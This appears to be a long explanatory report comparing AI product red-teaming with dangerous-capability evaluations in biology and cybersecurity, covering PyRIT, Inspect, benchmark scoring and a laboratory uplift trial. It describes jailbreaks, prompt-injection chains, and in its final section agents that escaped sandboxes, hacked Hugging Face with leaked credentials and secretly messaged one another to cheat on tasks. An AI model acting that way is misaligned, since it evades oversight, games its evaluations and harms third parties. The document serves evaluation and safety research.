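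Later testing shows why testers should keep looking for failures after a model resists known attacks. When Microsoft released the multilingual Phi-3.5 models, fluent speakers manually attacked the larger one in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. It generally resisted direct requests and common jailbreaks, but role-playing over several messages got it to produce violent and sexual content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages.

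None of these figures measures what the models could do if they didn't refuse.

Capability evaluators also alternate between testing and repair, but they repair the test set-up rather than the model. If an agent fails because its instructions are confusing or it can't open a file, they fix the problem and rerun the task, until further changes stop improving its performance. People who have worked on a break-fix cycle would be used to tracking versions and rerunning old tests, but they would have to learn to treat a rise in harmful performance as progress. They would also need to reserve some tasks for the final measurement, because a set-up tuned on a few tasks may do unusually well on them, much as a model can learn the prompts a red team uses most.

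### What PyRIT can do with agents

An agent can do damage without writing anything offensive, so a tester who reads only its replies may miss the failure. The Cloud Security Alliance found this to be PyRIT's main weakness when it assessed the tool for agent testing in a project with the OWASP AI Exchange. PyRIT doesn't itself track an agent's internal state and permissions or run the agent's tools. A tester can tell an agent that it has been promoted to administrator and score its reply, but PyRIT won't detect whether the agent's permissions changed.

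The Alliance estimated that PyRIT covers over 95% of core red-teaming work and about 40% of system-level agent testing. These figures are judgements about the software's features and don't measure the share of dangerous agents it would catch. The Alliance also found that PyRIT could run long conversations but had no built-in way to detect drift in an agent's behaviour over time.

PyRIT has changed since that assessment. Version 1.0.0 came out on 24 July 2026 and version 1.1.0 on 4 September, according to *PyRIT Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake. In October, Microsoft's package page, *Python Risk Identification Tool for generative AI (PyRIT)*, still listed 1.1.0 as the newest release. Version 1.0.0 reorganised the framework, renamed some of its main parts, changed how it stores conversations and added attack techniques from garak, another testing tool. These changes should make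 PyRIT easier to extend, but none of them provides an environment where an agent can carry out a long task.

PyRIT users can connect an agent themselves by writing a custom target. Microsoft's training exercise *Task 02* has them do this because PyRIT had no ready-made way to call an agent in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. The exercise also includes an attempt to trick a language model into writing ransomware. Azure's content restrictions block the request and the log shows an error, so a capability evaluator gets no data on whether the model could have written it.

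Microsoft has built two more tools on PyRIT that come closer to testing agents. The first is the hosted AI Red Teaming Agent. Microsoft (2025) announced a public preview of its new features for agents in November 2025. Developers can run the tool from a web page without writing code, and according to Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent*, it supplies seed prompts or attack objectives for each kind of risk.

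The hosted tool tests whether an agent leaks sensitive data, takes prohibited actions, breaks the rules of its task, or obeys malicious instructions hidden in documents and tool outputs. It can check tool calls as well as text. To test how the agent responds to hidden instructions, it uses mock tools that return prepared results. A person has to confirm the list of prohibited actions before the test begins, because companies may differ on whether an agent can issue refunds, for example.

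Its test for data leaks is sensible for a product but can be wrong for a capability evaluation. The software counts any text in the format of, say, a bank account number as a leak, whether the number is real or the agent made it up, which is reasonable caution about privacy. In a hacking test, though, an invented password is a failure, and counting it as a success would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

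The second tool, RAMPART, is for engineers who want to test an agent each time they change it. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* says RAMPART checks which tools an agent uses, what side effects follow, and whether the agent stays within set limits. Engineers can turn a red team's finding into a permanent test to catch the problem if a later change brings it back. RAMPART's coverage is most mature for hidden instructions in documents, emails and similar material.

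RAMPART can repeat a test and require, for example, that the agent behaves safely in at least 80% of runs. If the runs are independent, an agent that is safe only 70% of the time has about a 38% chance of passing a test with ten runs, but only about a 2% chance with 100 runs.

An 80% pass mark may be adequate for checking whether an update has made things worse, but it would be a poor way to rule out a dangerous capability. An agent that completed a harmful action in 20% of runs would pass, although an attacker who could keep trying would probably soon succeed. An incompetent agent might also pass every time because it failed to complete the harmful action, but it could succeed with better software or a better model.

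The Cloud Security Alliance says that Microsoft and other model developers use PyRIT extensively to red-team foundation models, and Microsoft's red team used it on OpenAI's GPT-5. But using it on a powerful model isn't necessarily a capability evaluation. In its summary of the red team's lessons, Microsoft lists "dangerous capabilities" among the scenarios the team has tackled and gives generating hazardous content as its example. The published case that fits is the jailbreak with instructions written across an image. The team tested whether the model would produce the content, and Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report measuring how much the content would have helped anyone.

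### What an agent evaluation needs

Inspect is an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. It can run ordinary question sets and use language models as graders, so it overlaps with PyRIT. It can also give a model a computer to work on.

In a simple hacking task, the model might have to break into a second machine and read a secret string from a file. The evaluator writes the instructions, prepares both machines and records the correct string. Inspect then starts the machines as containers, isolated software environments that behave much like separate computers. When the model issues a command, Inspect runs it inside the container and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next command. Files the model creates and programs it starts remain in the container for later steps.

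A mock tool for this task would be hard to build. Its designer can prepare a convincing reply in advance to one request for a customer's record, but a hacker might try any of thousands of commands, and the correct result of each depends on the commands before it. The easiest way to produce correct results is to run a real machine.

Each attempt should start from a fresh copy of the environment. Otherwise, the model could reuse access left over from its first attempt, and the evaluator would count two successes when the model had found the way in only once. Starting a new conversation in PyRIT gives a chatbot a clean start, but it doesn't restore a file that an agent has deleted.

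The evaluator also has to decide when an attempt ends. Inspect can limit the time, the number of messages or the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The limit can determine the result. Suppose a model solves 10% of the tasks with one million tokens, 20% with two million and 30% with four million. Reporting only the first figure would understate what a patient attacker could do, and even the last wouldn't show how much further the score might rise. Evaluators should therefore try several limits and see whether performance levels off.

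At the end, a scorer can compare the model's answer with the secret string or examine the machines directly. This gives a clearer result than judging whether a paragraph is harmful, but the result can still be wrong. The model might find the string in a file the evaluator forgot to remove, or the second machine might have crashed, making the task impossible. Someone should confirm that a known solution works and read a sample of both successes and failures.

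Scoring only the final result can also hide a lot of progress. A model that completes nine steps of a ten-step attack gets zero, the same as a model that fails near the start. An evaluator who wants early warning can score the intermediate steps too. Those scores would be useful if the threat model includes a human attacker who could supply the missing step.

The last part is a comparison with people, called a human baseline. Inspect lets a person attempt the same task in the same environment and records how they do. Evaluators need skilled people's completion times to estimate a model's time horizon. People can also use PyRIT through a graphical interface called CoPyRIT, which Microsoft's *PyRIT* describes as a tool for human-led red-teaming, but they use it to attack the model rather than to attempt the model's task.

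### Which parts a product team could reuse

The overlap is greatest in the parts that handle traffic and records, and smallest in the parts that decide what happened.

| Component | In PyRIT | In an Inspect agent evaluation | Use to a product team moving over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Seed prompts and attack objectives | Instructions, files, prepared machines and a correct result | Question sets transfer, but agent tasks need new material |
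| Connection to the model | Ready-made or custom targets | Connections to many model providers | Largely reusable |
| Changes to the input | Converters and jailbreaks | Better instructions, tools and scaffolding | Useful for testing safeguards, and seldom needed with a helpful-only model |
| Environment | A conversation, plus any outside system the tester connects | Isolated machines that keep their state during an attempt | Mostly new work |
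| End of an attempt | Success or a limit on turns | Success or a limit on messages, tokens or time | The idea transfers, but the budgets are much larger |
| Scoring | Usually a judgement about the reply | A check of the answer or the state of the machine | Text graders transfer to question sets, but agent tasks need new checks |
| Records | Stored conversations and scores | Full logs of messages, commands and results | Largely reusable |
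| People | Attack the model and review its scores | Review results and attempt the same tasks | Reviewing transfers, but a baseline needs new participants |

How much a team can reuse therefore depends on the evaluation. PyRIT could have handled most of the mechanical work in Nova Premier's biology test by sending the 120 prompts, storing the replies and passing them to the three experts for scoring. The team would have needed to turn off the converters, use a helpful-only model if it had one, and record refusals separately from wrong answers.

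PyRIT would have supplied much less for Amazon's later hacking tests. It lets a programmer write a custom target that passes instructions to an agent on a separate Linux machine, and a custom scorer that checks whether the agent found the hidden string. But someone would still have to do most of the work, which is building the machine and the network, resetting them after each attempt and making sure that every challenge has a solution. An experienced penetration tester (someone companies hire to break into their systems) would probably be better prepared for that work than someone who had spent years writing jailbreaks.

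## Biological tests and the expertise they need

Software such as PyRIT can automate the routine work of running a biological question set. The hard part is finding people who can write good questions and recognise wrong answers, and who know what stops a real attacker.

Developers use roughly four kinds of biological test. Knowledge questions check what a model knows. Troubleshooting questions describe a failed experiment and ask how to fix it. In expert probing, specialists question the model freely and judge its answers. Uplift trials compare people who have the model with people who don't. The tests become more realistic in that order, but also slower and more expensive.

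### Question sets and their human baselines

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 in August 2025 show how the first two kinds work. One set of long-form questions covered five stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI wrote the questions and the marking scheme with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience with dangerous pathogens in national security work. An earlier OpenAI model graded the answers, and a biosecurity expert checked that the grades made sense. The helpful-only version of GPT-5 seemed able to pull together relevant information on all five stages.

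A second set had 350 unpublished questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. Each question comes with several statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. All the models OpenAI tested did better than the median expert, who scored 22.1%. That score is better than it looks, because a question with four statements has 16 possible combinations of answers and one with ten has 1,024.

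The third set had 108 questions about published laboratory protocols. The question writers put a serious error into each protocol and described the result, and the model had to explain in its own words how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience took the same test. The median scientist scored 42%, and every model scored lower.

So in mid-2025 the same models beat specialists on one troubleshooting test and lost to them on another.

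### GPT-6 Astra's scores

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports newer versions of these tests. OpenAI uses four of them to decide whether a model reaches its High level for biology, at which the model could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. OpenAI thinks one of the main obstacles novices face is learning hands-on laboratory skills, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work and rarely write down.

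The table shows Astra's scores as percentages. OpenAI published the first three columns. The last column is calculated from them and assumes that OpenAI first marked each refusal as wrong.

| Test | Questions | Expert score to beat | Astra | Refusals counted as correct | Refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31 | 55.8 | 63.1 | 60 |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54 | 41.4 | 45.4 | 43 |
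| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80 | 63.3 | 90.0 | 86 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4 | 48.4 | 63.5 | 57 |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper bound. This choice matters a lot on the tacit-knowledge test, where Astra refused or only partly answered about a quarter of the questions. A developer that counted refusals as wrong would have reported 63.3%, well below the experts' 80%. Leaving refusals out gives 86%, so Astra scores above the experts whether refusals are excluded or counted as correct. OpenAI attributes the largest jumps in adjusted scores mostly to safety training that made Astra refuse more often, not to new ability in biology.

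The choice of human comparison matters as much. Astra scored similarly on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, but it missed the expert score on the first and beat it on the second, mainly because the experts had found the second test harder. TroubleshootingBench uses unpublished protocols that scientists have personally used. Its comparison group was 12 people, so the 80th percentile depends on the scores of one or two of them.

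OpenAI has also described the same human scores in different ways. In the GPT-5 document, 22.1% on the virology test is the median expert's score, but in the Astra document it is the mean of 36 experts. OpenAI called the 54% on ProtocolQA a "consensus" baseline in 2025 and the 80th percentile in 2026. A consensus score usually comes from marking the answer that most experts gave to each question, so it measures a group, while the 80th percentile is the score of one strong individual. Beating the group would be more impressive. People who have labelled data for bias tests should be good at noticing this kind of problem, even if they couldn't answer any of the test questions.

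OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High in biology as a precaution because the model passed three of the four tests. It is considering retiring two of those three because they may now be too easy to show differences between newer models.

The next level, Critical, covers a model that helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or that completes the whole engineering process without a person. In OpenAI's newest tests for this level, models have to predict the results of laboratory experiments, mostly unpublished. In one test, a model is given the effects of about half of a set of mutations on a well-studied human protein and has to predict the effects of the rest. Astra scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, and a helpful-only version scored 0.35. OpenAI had set the threshold at 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra also fell short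 on the other three tests, so OpenAI didn't treat it as Critical.

These tests are better than most because they use unpublished results. But OpenAI admits that the thresholds were difficult to set, and predicting how a harmless protein behaves is only an indirect measure of the ability to design something dangerous.

OpenAI is also retiring two older tests because of flaws in both. One test gave a model five designed proteins and asked which would bind to a target. The test was meant to hide the fact that exactly one would work, but while reading transcripts, OpenAI found that some interim versions of its models had inferred this from a software variable name containing "single_true". A biologist could have approved every question without noticing this leak, which an experienced software tester might have caught earlier. The other test scored DNA designs using a second model's predictions,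 so a high score could mean that the tested model had learned to copy the second model's mistakes.

### Who can judge an answer

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that language models work well as graders for simple tasks such as recognising hate speech or explicit sexual content. In medicine, cybersecurity and CBRN, they think only subject-matter experts can evaluate the content accurately.

Members of the public can judge many product failures, since most adults can tell whether a reply is insulting or encourages violence. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had 324 crowdworkers make nearly 39,000 attempts to get harmful responses out of language models. Anthropic's 2023 biosecurity project needed specialists instead.

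A grader without the right knowledge can overestimate or underestimate the danger of a response. They may rate a confidently written protocol full of technical terms as dangerous when it is useless, or overlook a remark about storage temperature that is the one thing a struggling novice needed to know. Adding more crowdworkers wouldn't fix this, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

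Experts can find problems that even a good marking scheme misses. SecureBio, the biosecurity group that tested GPT-5, also tested Astra before its release. One of its tests concerns ways around the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. A helpful-only version of Astra gave the first response SecureBio had seen earn full marks on both of the test's criteria. SecureBio's experts then reviewed the response and raised concerns about its efficiency and reliability that an automated grader would probably not have raised. It therefore remains unclear whether the approach would work in practice.

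However, experts don't have to read every response. OpenAI's use of a model to grade answers to the long-form questions looks like a sensible compromise for large tests. Experts contribute to the questions, marking scheme and checks, while the model does the repetitive grading. This grading is likely to fail when the model being tested gives an answer that the experts didn't anticipate.

What the experts are asked to judge also matters. For GPT-5, OpenAI recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement to test how useful the model was for planning violent attacks. They saw responses from GPT-5 and the older o3 side by side, without knowing which was which, and rated GPT-5's as safer 65% of the time. This is a good way to compare two models, but it doesn't measure how much either would help an attacker who already has a search engine.

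Microsoft's red team also tested GPT-5. More than 70 of the company's security and safety experts took part, and PyRIT generated almost a million conversations across 18 areas of harm. One area included CBRN uplift for novices and experts, so the team was already working on the subject by 2025. But the published summary mostly compares GPT-5's safety with o3's and describes how hard GPT-5 was to jailbreak. It reports no comparison between people with and without access to the model.

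### A trial in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) compared novices doing real laboratory work with and without language models. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

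The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025. They had five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a modified virus of a kind that laboratories use to carry genes into cells, and measuring RNA. Staff told them what to achieve but gave them no protocols and didn't say which materials to use.

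Hong and colleagues took care to keep the comparison fair. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before random assignment. Firewalls blocked AI tools for the internet group, including AI summaries in search engines, and only four people in that group reported using AI anyway. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

The main result was the share of participants who completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

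The models may still have made a difference. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with the models having cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 40.4% with language models and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

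The other results mostly favour the language models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days earlier. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% to 62.5%) and statistically significant, but analysing only this group weakens the protection against bias that random assignment provides.

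Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead on 21 of them. But the steps aren't independent. Someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so an early lead shows up again in later steps.

After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks. They estimated that language models would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models probably helped modestly, but they may not have helped at all.

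### Why the models didn't help more

Transcripts of the participants' conversations partly explain this result. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but assembling DNA required them to analyse sequences and recommend particular materials, which they often got wrong. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often.

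The people with access to the models were also not very good at using them. Two in five never uploaded a picture to a model, even though much of the work involved judging how something looked. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single language model.

An evaluator who is good at elicitation wouldn't see these problems, because a novice gets whatever answers their own questions produce and may not know when those answers are wrong. A product red team that imitates ordinary users has relevant experience, because it is used to thinking about how people misunderstand a system.

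The trial also gives some reason to be careful with expert opinion. In a companion study, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the people with models and 12% of the others would complete the central tasks, and both figures were far too high. But growing cells was much easier than Hong and colleagues had expected. They had thought it would be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without one.

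In one trial with simplified tasks, most people failed to assemble DNA, which depends more on choosing the right sequences and materials than on tacit skill. Some tacit skills, meanwhile, may be easy to learn from videos. These results fit poorly with threat models that treat tacit knowledge as the main obstacle, though one such trial isn't enough to settle where the obstacles are. Evaluators who ask experts to identify a bottleneck should still check the answer, where they can, by watching novices try the task.

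### What the trial means for later models

The language models in the trial were the best available in mid-2025, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended. The developers' safety classifiers were off, although that alone wouldn't undo a model's training to refuse.

Models have improved much since then, at least on tests. On SecureBio's virology test, GPT-5 scored 41.4% and Astra scored 57.8%. If newer models make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, they could remove the problem that held participants back. People have also had another year to learn to use the models.

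Nobody can convert 16 extra points on a virology test into a success rate in the lab. The models of mid-2025 already outscored expert virologists on the same kind of question, yet novices with access to them still mostly failed at the lab work in the trial. This is strong evidence that we can't tell from a test score how dangerous Astra is, though only weak evidence that it is safe.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial was easier in some ways than a real attack would be, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials, and never had to join the separate tasks into one project. It was harder in other ways, since a determined attacker might practise with the models for longer than four hours or use software that automates parts of the work.

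Trials like this are also too slow for deciding whether to release a particular model. The last session was in August 2025 and the results came out in February 2026, when the models the participants had used were no longer the newest. Developers will probably have to keep using question sets for release decisions and run occasional trials to learn how far to trust the scores. OpenAI says that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion that Astra belongs at the High level.

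A large technology company could help with such a trial because its product teams already run randomised experiments to compare versions of a feature, so they know about control groups and sample sizes. They would still need a suitable laboratory, safety training, approval from an ethics board, and biologists to define and measure success. Hong and colleagues also had an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, which considered whether publishing the results would be risky. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on that board, but had no authority over the trial's design.

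### Security testing applied to DNA orders

The best case that security skills carry over to biology comes from Microsoft researchers. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to check whether a customer has requested part of a known toxin or dangerous virus. In a paper in *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues tested this software much as a security team would test a product. They used AI protein-design tools to produce altered versions of known harmful proteins, and the screening software missed many of them.

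They then followed the usual practice for a serious software flaw. They told the people responsible for the screening software before telling the public, helped develop fixes, retested the software, and restricted access to the most sensitive details. The fixes greatly improved detection, although some altered sequences still got through.

Microsoft's red team would recognize nearly every stage of this work. In the team's terms, the screening software is the System and its reliance on resemblance to known sequences is the Weakness, which the researchers worked with the software's developers to repair. Cybersecurity experts have spent decades developing rules for disclosing flaws without helping attackers, and biologists can use those rules with few changes.

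But the project also needed people who understood proteins. They had to choose which proteins mattered and estimate whether an altered version would still work, because a sequence that evades the software but does nothing is no threat. The researchers made these estimates by computer and didn't produce the proteins. The study tested a safeguard, not a person's ability to cause harm, so it doesn't show how much the design tools would help a novice. It is good evidence that security methods carry over when biologists are part of the team, but not that security testers could have done the work alone.

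### Where a company can find the experts

Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by following the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code calls for teams that assess severe risks to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the particular risk. Its examples of qualifications include a relevant PhD and three years of applied experience in the field. An experienced jailbreaker could provide the technical expertise on a team testing for biological risks, but the team would also need someone with expertise in biology.

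In May 2026, Microsoft made agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute to test its frontier models and assess their safeguards. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says the company does many kinds of testing itself, but testing for national security and large-scale public safety depends on expertise "uniquely held" by these government institutes and the agencies they work with.

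A government may have secret information about which groups want a biological weapon and what has stopped them, and a company can't get that information by hiring people. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from several agencies may take part. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* adds that developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, which deals with the problem of models refusing test requests.

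"Uniquely" is too strong for biology as a whole, though. SecureBio is a non-profit, Nemesys Insights is a private firm, and a small research group called Active Site ran the laboratory trial. A company without biologists can buy much of what it needs, but it can't buy access to intelligence about real attackers, or perhaps the independence that makes a favourable result believable.

Microsoft says it will do more than hand over its models. In the US, it plans to build on its red team's research to help develop better methods, datasets and workflows for adversarial testing. In the UK, it will work on methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them. This division of labour seems reasonable, with the company contributing its experience of testing at scale and the governments their knowledge of the threats. Mitchell (2026), in *Microsoft revamps responsible AI rules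 amid agentic risks*, reports that the company has also worked on evaluation with institutes in Australia and Singapore.

In July 2026, Microsoft's red team also began the External Red Team Alliance, a programme to bring in outside researchers. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* says that many of the most serious failures require expertise that no single internal team can fully reproduce. Through the programme, Microsoft has funded 18 university laboratories on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can take part directly in red-teaming.

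The gifts are unlikely to produce a biology programme by themselves. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) puts the gift to the University of Washington at $25,000. If the others were the same size, the total would be $450,000. The gifts also come without conditions, which protects the researchers' independence but means Microsoft can't require anyone to work on a particular test.

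The specialist network is more relevant because its members could judge material that the red team can't. Microsoft says it wants people who know particular attacks, languages, cultures or technical fields. Its announcement discusses cybersecurity at some length but doesn't mention biology, so it is unclear whether the network will include anyone who could tell a working protocol from one that only looks plausible.

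## Cyber tests: shared skills and containment

Security red-teamers should find cyber evaluations much more familiar than biological ones. They already know the stages of an attack, what a realistic target looks like and how much damage a flaw could do. They can also usually check whether an attack works by running it on a practice machine.

### Ordinary security work on AI products

Much red-teaming of AI products is conventional security testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an application that used generative AI to process videos and contained an outdated version of FFmpeg, a program for handling video. That version had a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an attacker make a server send requests on the attacker's behalf. A company's servers can often reach internal systems that outsiders can't, so someone who uploaded a malicious video could potentially have got into those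 systems and gained extra privileges.

The testers recorded the attack in three stages: scanning the application's services, getting in through one that faced the public, and gaining privileges. All three come from the ATT&CK catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, and none depends on the AI model. The application's developers updated FFmpeg and moved FFmpeg into an isolated environment without network access.

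This wasn't an unusual find for the team. *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications* (BlueHat India, 2024), the abstract of a talk by Microsoft's red team, says that prompt injection gets the attention but traditional security failures still have "top billing". Its examples include login credentials left in a Copilot's source code.

Some attacks combine old and new methods. In one operation Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, testers used prompt injection to identify an application's internal functions. They then planted hidden instructions that made the application write a script to run those functions, and used the script to take private user data. A tester who can plan that sequence is well placed to judge whether a model's plan for attacking a network makes sense.

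Bullwinkel and colleagues also say that ordinary security flaws, unlike bias or harmful content, are usually reproducible, explainable and easy to rate for severity. This makes cyber tests relatively easy to score. But a flaw's severity is a poor guide to the danger of the model that exploited it, because some severe flaws are so easy to exploit that success demonstrates very little skill.

### When the model is the attacker

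In product red-teaming, people attack an AI system, whereas in a cyber capability evaluation the model attacks a target, usually ordinary software. People build the target, set the goal and keep the attack from spreading. An experienced human attacker can help with all of this. They know what obstacles a real network would have, and when a model fails, they can often tell from the log whether it lacked the skill or just a tool.

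*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) turns exercises for human red-teamers into a capability test. The researchers work at Dreadnode, an AI security company, and took the benchmark's 70 capture-the-flag challenges from Crucible, the company's practice site. In each challenge, a language model attacks an AI system by writing and running Python code. Twenty of the challenges involve prompt injection, and five involve model inversion, or recovering information about a model's training data from its outputs. The attacking model gets the same description and starter code as a human player and succeeds if it submits the correct hidden text, called the flag.

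Most of the models had ten attempts at each challenge. The models in the table are long out of date, but the results show why the choice of success measure matters.

| Model | Challenges solved at least once | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43 of 70 (61%) | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 of 70 (56%) | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 29 of 70 (41%) | 26.9% |
| Llama 4 (17B) | 7 of 70 (10%) | 1.0% |

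Claude and Gemini solved nearly the same number of challenges, but Claude was much more reliable. Llama solved seven challenges but succeeded in only about seven of its 700 attempts, so it must have solved each one about once. With a single attempt per challenge, it would have solved fewer than one challenge on average.

Dawson and colleagues also report that models took minutes to solve challenges that typically take people hours or days, and that they were more than 5,000 times faster than people on hard challenges. It is believable that the models were faster, but the size of the advantage depends on how human time is measured. Someone using a practice site may stop for dinner or come back the following week, and a fair baseline would count only the time they spent working. Almost all of the challenges are also public, so a model might have seen solutions in its training data.

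Capture-the-flag challenges are mostly self-contained puzzles, and good models eventually solve too many of them for the tests to be useful. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its cyber evaluations in February 2025 with 40 of them. It has since added two benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench, that test whether a model can find novel software vulnerabilities.

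Network ranges test something closer to a whole attack. A range is a practice network of several machines, where the attacker has to use what it gains from one machine to reach the next. A complete attack on one of the UK AI Security Institute's ranges takes 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts in April 2026, and a later checkpoint (saved version) of the model completed it in six of ten in May.

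Ten attempts per version are too few to prove that the newer one was better. Two equally good versions would differ by at least this much in roughly a quarter of such comparisons.

On long ranges, small gains in reliability can also produce large gains in the final score. If every step is equally likely to succeed and one failure ends the attempt, a model needs to succeed at 96.3% of steps to finish 30% of the time, and at 98.4% to finish 60% of the time. A model could therefore go from usually failing to usually succeeding without learning any new kind of attack. These percentages aren't estimates of the model's actual reliability, because real agents can often retry a step.

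A correct flag doesn't always prove that the model carried out the intended attack. OpenAI uses ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model has to develop a working attack on a piece of software. The published version checks that the model found the flag and exploited the intended vulnerability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's own version checked only for the flag. During tests in July 2026, many agents got the correct flag by cheating, because it was easy to work out from public code online. OpenAI's grader would have accepted those answers, so the scores could have overstated what the models could do.

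### Microsoft's cyber thresholds

An evaluator then has to relate flags and finished ranges to a company's risk levels. Microsoft uses these for offensive cyber operations:

| Level | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Low | Helps to gather public information about security threats, but can't meaningfully plan or carry out an attack |
| Medium | Helps a low-skilled person with simple spoofing, phishing or social engineering by partly automating tasks such as planning and choosing targets, but not the attack itself |
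| High | Gives a low-to-medium-skilled person meaningful uplift in creating and conducting highly disruptive or destructive attacks, for example by finding new chains of unknown flaws or developing complex malware |
| Critical | Gives a low-skilled person meaningful uplift in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, or enables a well-resourced expert to develop and carry out new, effective strategies against hardened targets |

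As with the biological scale, most of these levels depend on how much the model helps a person with a given level of skill. In biology, estimating that takes a slow, expensive trial because someone has to do the laboratory work. A cyber evaluator can sometimes avoid such a trial, because if a model completes a realistic attack by itself, a low-skilled person with the same model and software could presumably get the same result by asking for it. Failure is less informative, since a skilled hacker could take over where the model got stuck.

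The top two levels are hard to tell apart. A model that lets a beginner find and exploit an unknown flaw in an important system seems to fit both. Security testers could help, because they have long experience judging which vulnerabilities are major and which targets are hardened. They would have less basis for judging how much uplift is "meaningful".

All four levels also assume that a person wants the attack. In 2026, several models attacked real organisations that nobody had asked them to attack.

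### Tests that reached real systems

Penetration testers work under written rules. The client authorises the test before it starts, because the same work could be a crime without permission. The two sides also agree beforehand which systems are in scope, what methods the testers may use, whom to call if something breaks and when to stop.

The largest of the 2026 incidents began at OpenAI. Agents were working on ExploitGym in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to have no direct internet access. They could reach Artifactory, a shared service that supplied software packages and could itself go online. OpenAI reports that from 8 July, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. They then found login credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online and used some to get into Hugging Face, apparently in search of solutions to their tasks. Between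 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents weren't supposed to communicate with one another, but they had turned Artifactory into a message board. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's finding that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face directly. METR's independent investigation was short. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts part of METR's account.

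Tasks that may have been impossible contributed to the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. That makes any given unsolved task about 47 times as likely to come up as any given solved one. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to start probing the sandbox.

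Some of the effort didn't even help the agents cheat. Agents that had read about ExploitGym's second check kept attacking Hugging Face for days after finding the flag, although OpenAI's grader didn't run that check.

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cyber evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July. All three happened in environments run by Irregular, a security-testing company. The models were doing capture-the-flag tasks, and their prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the models could reach the internet.

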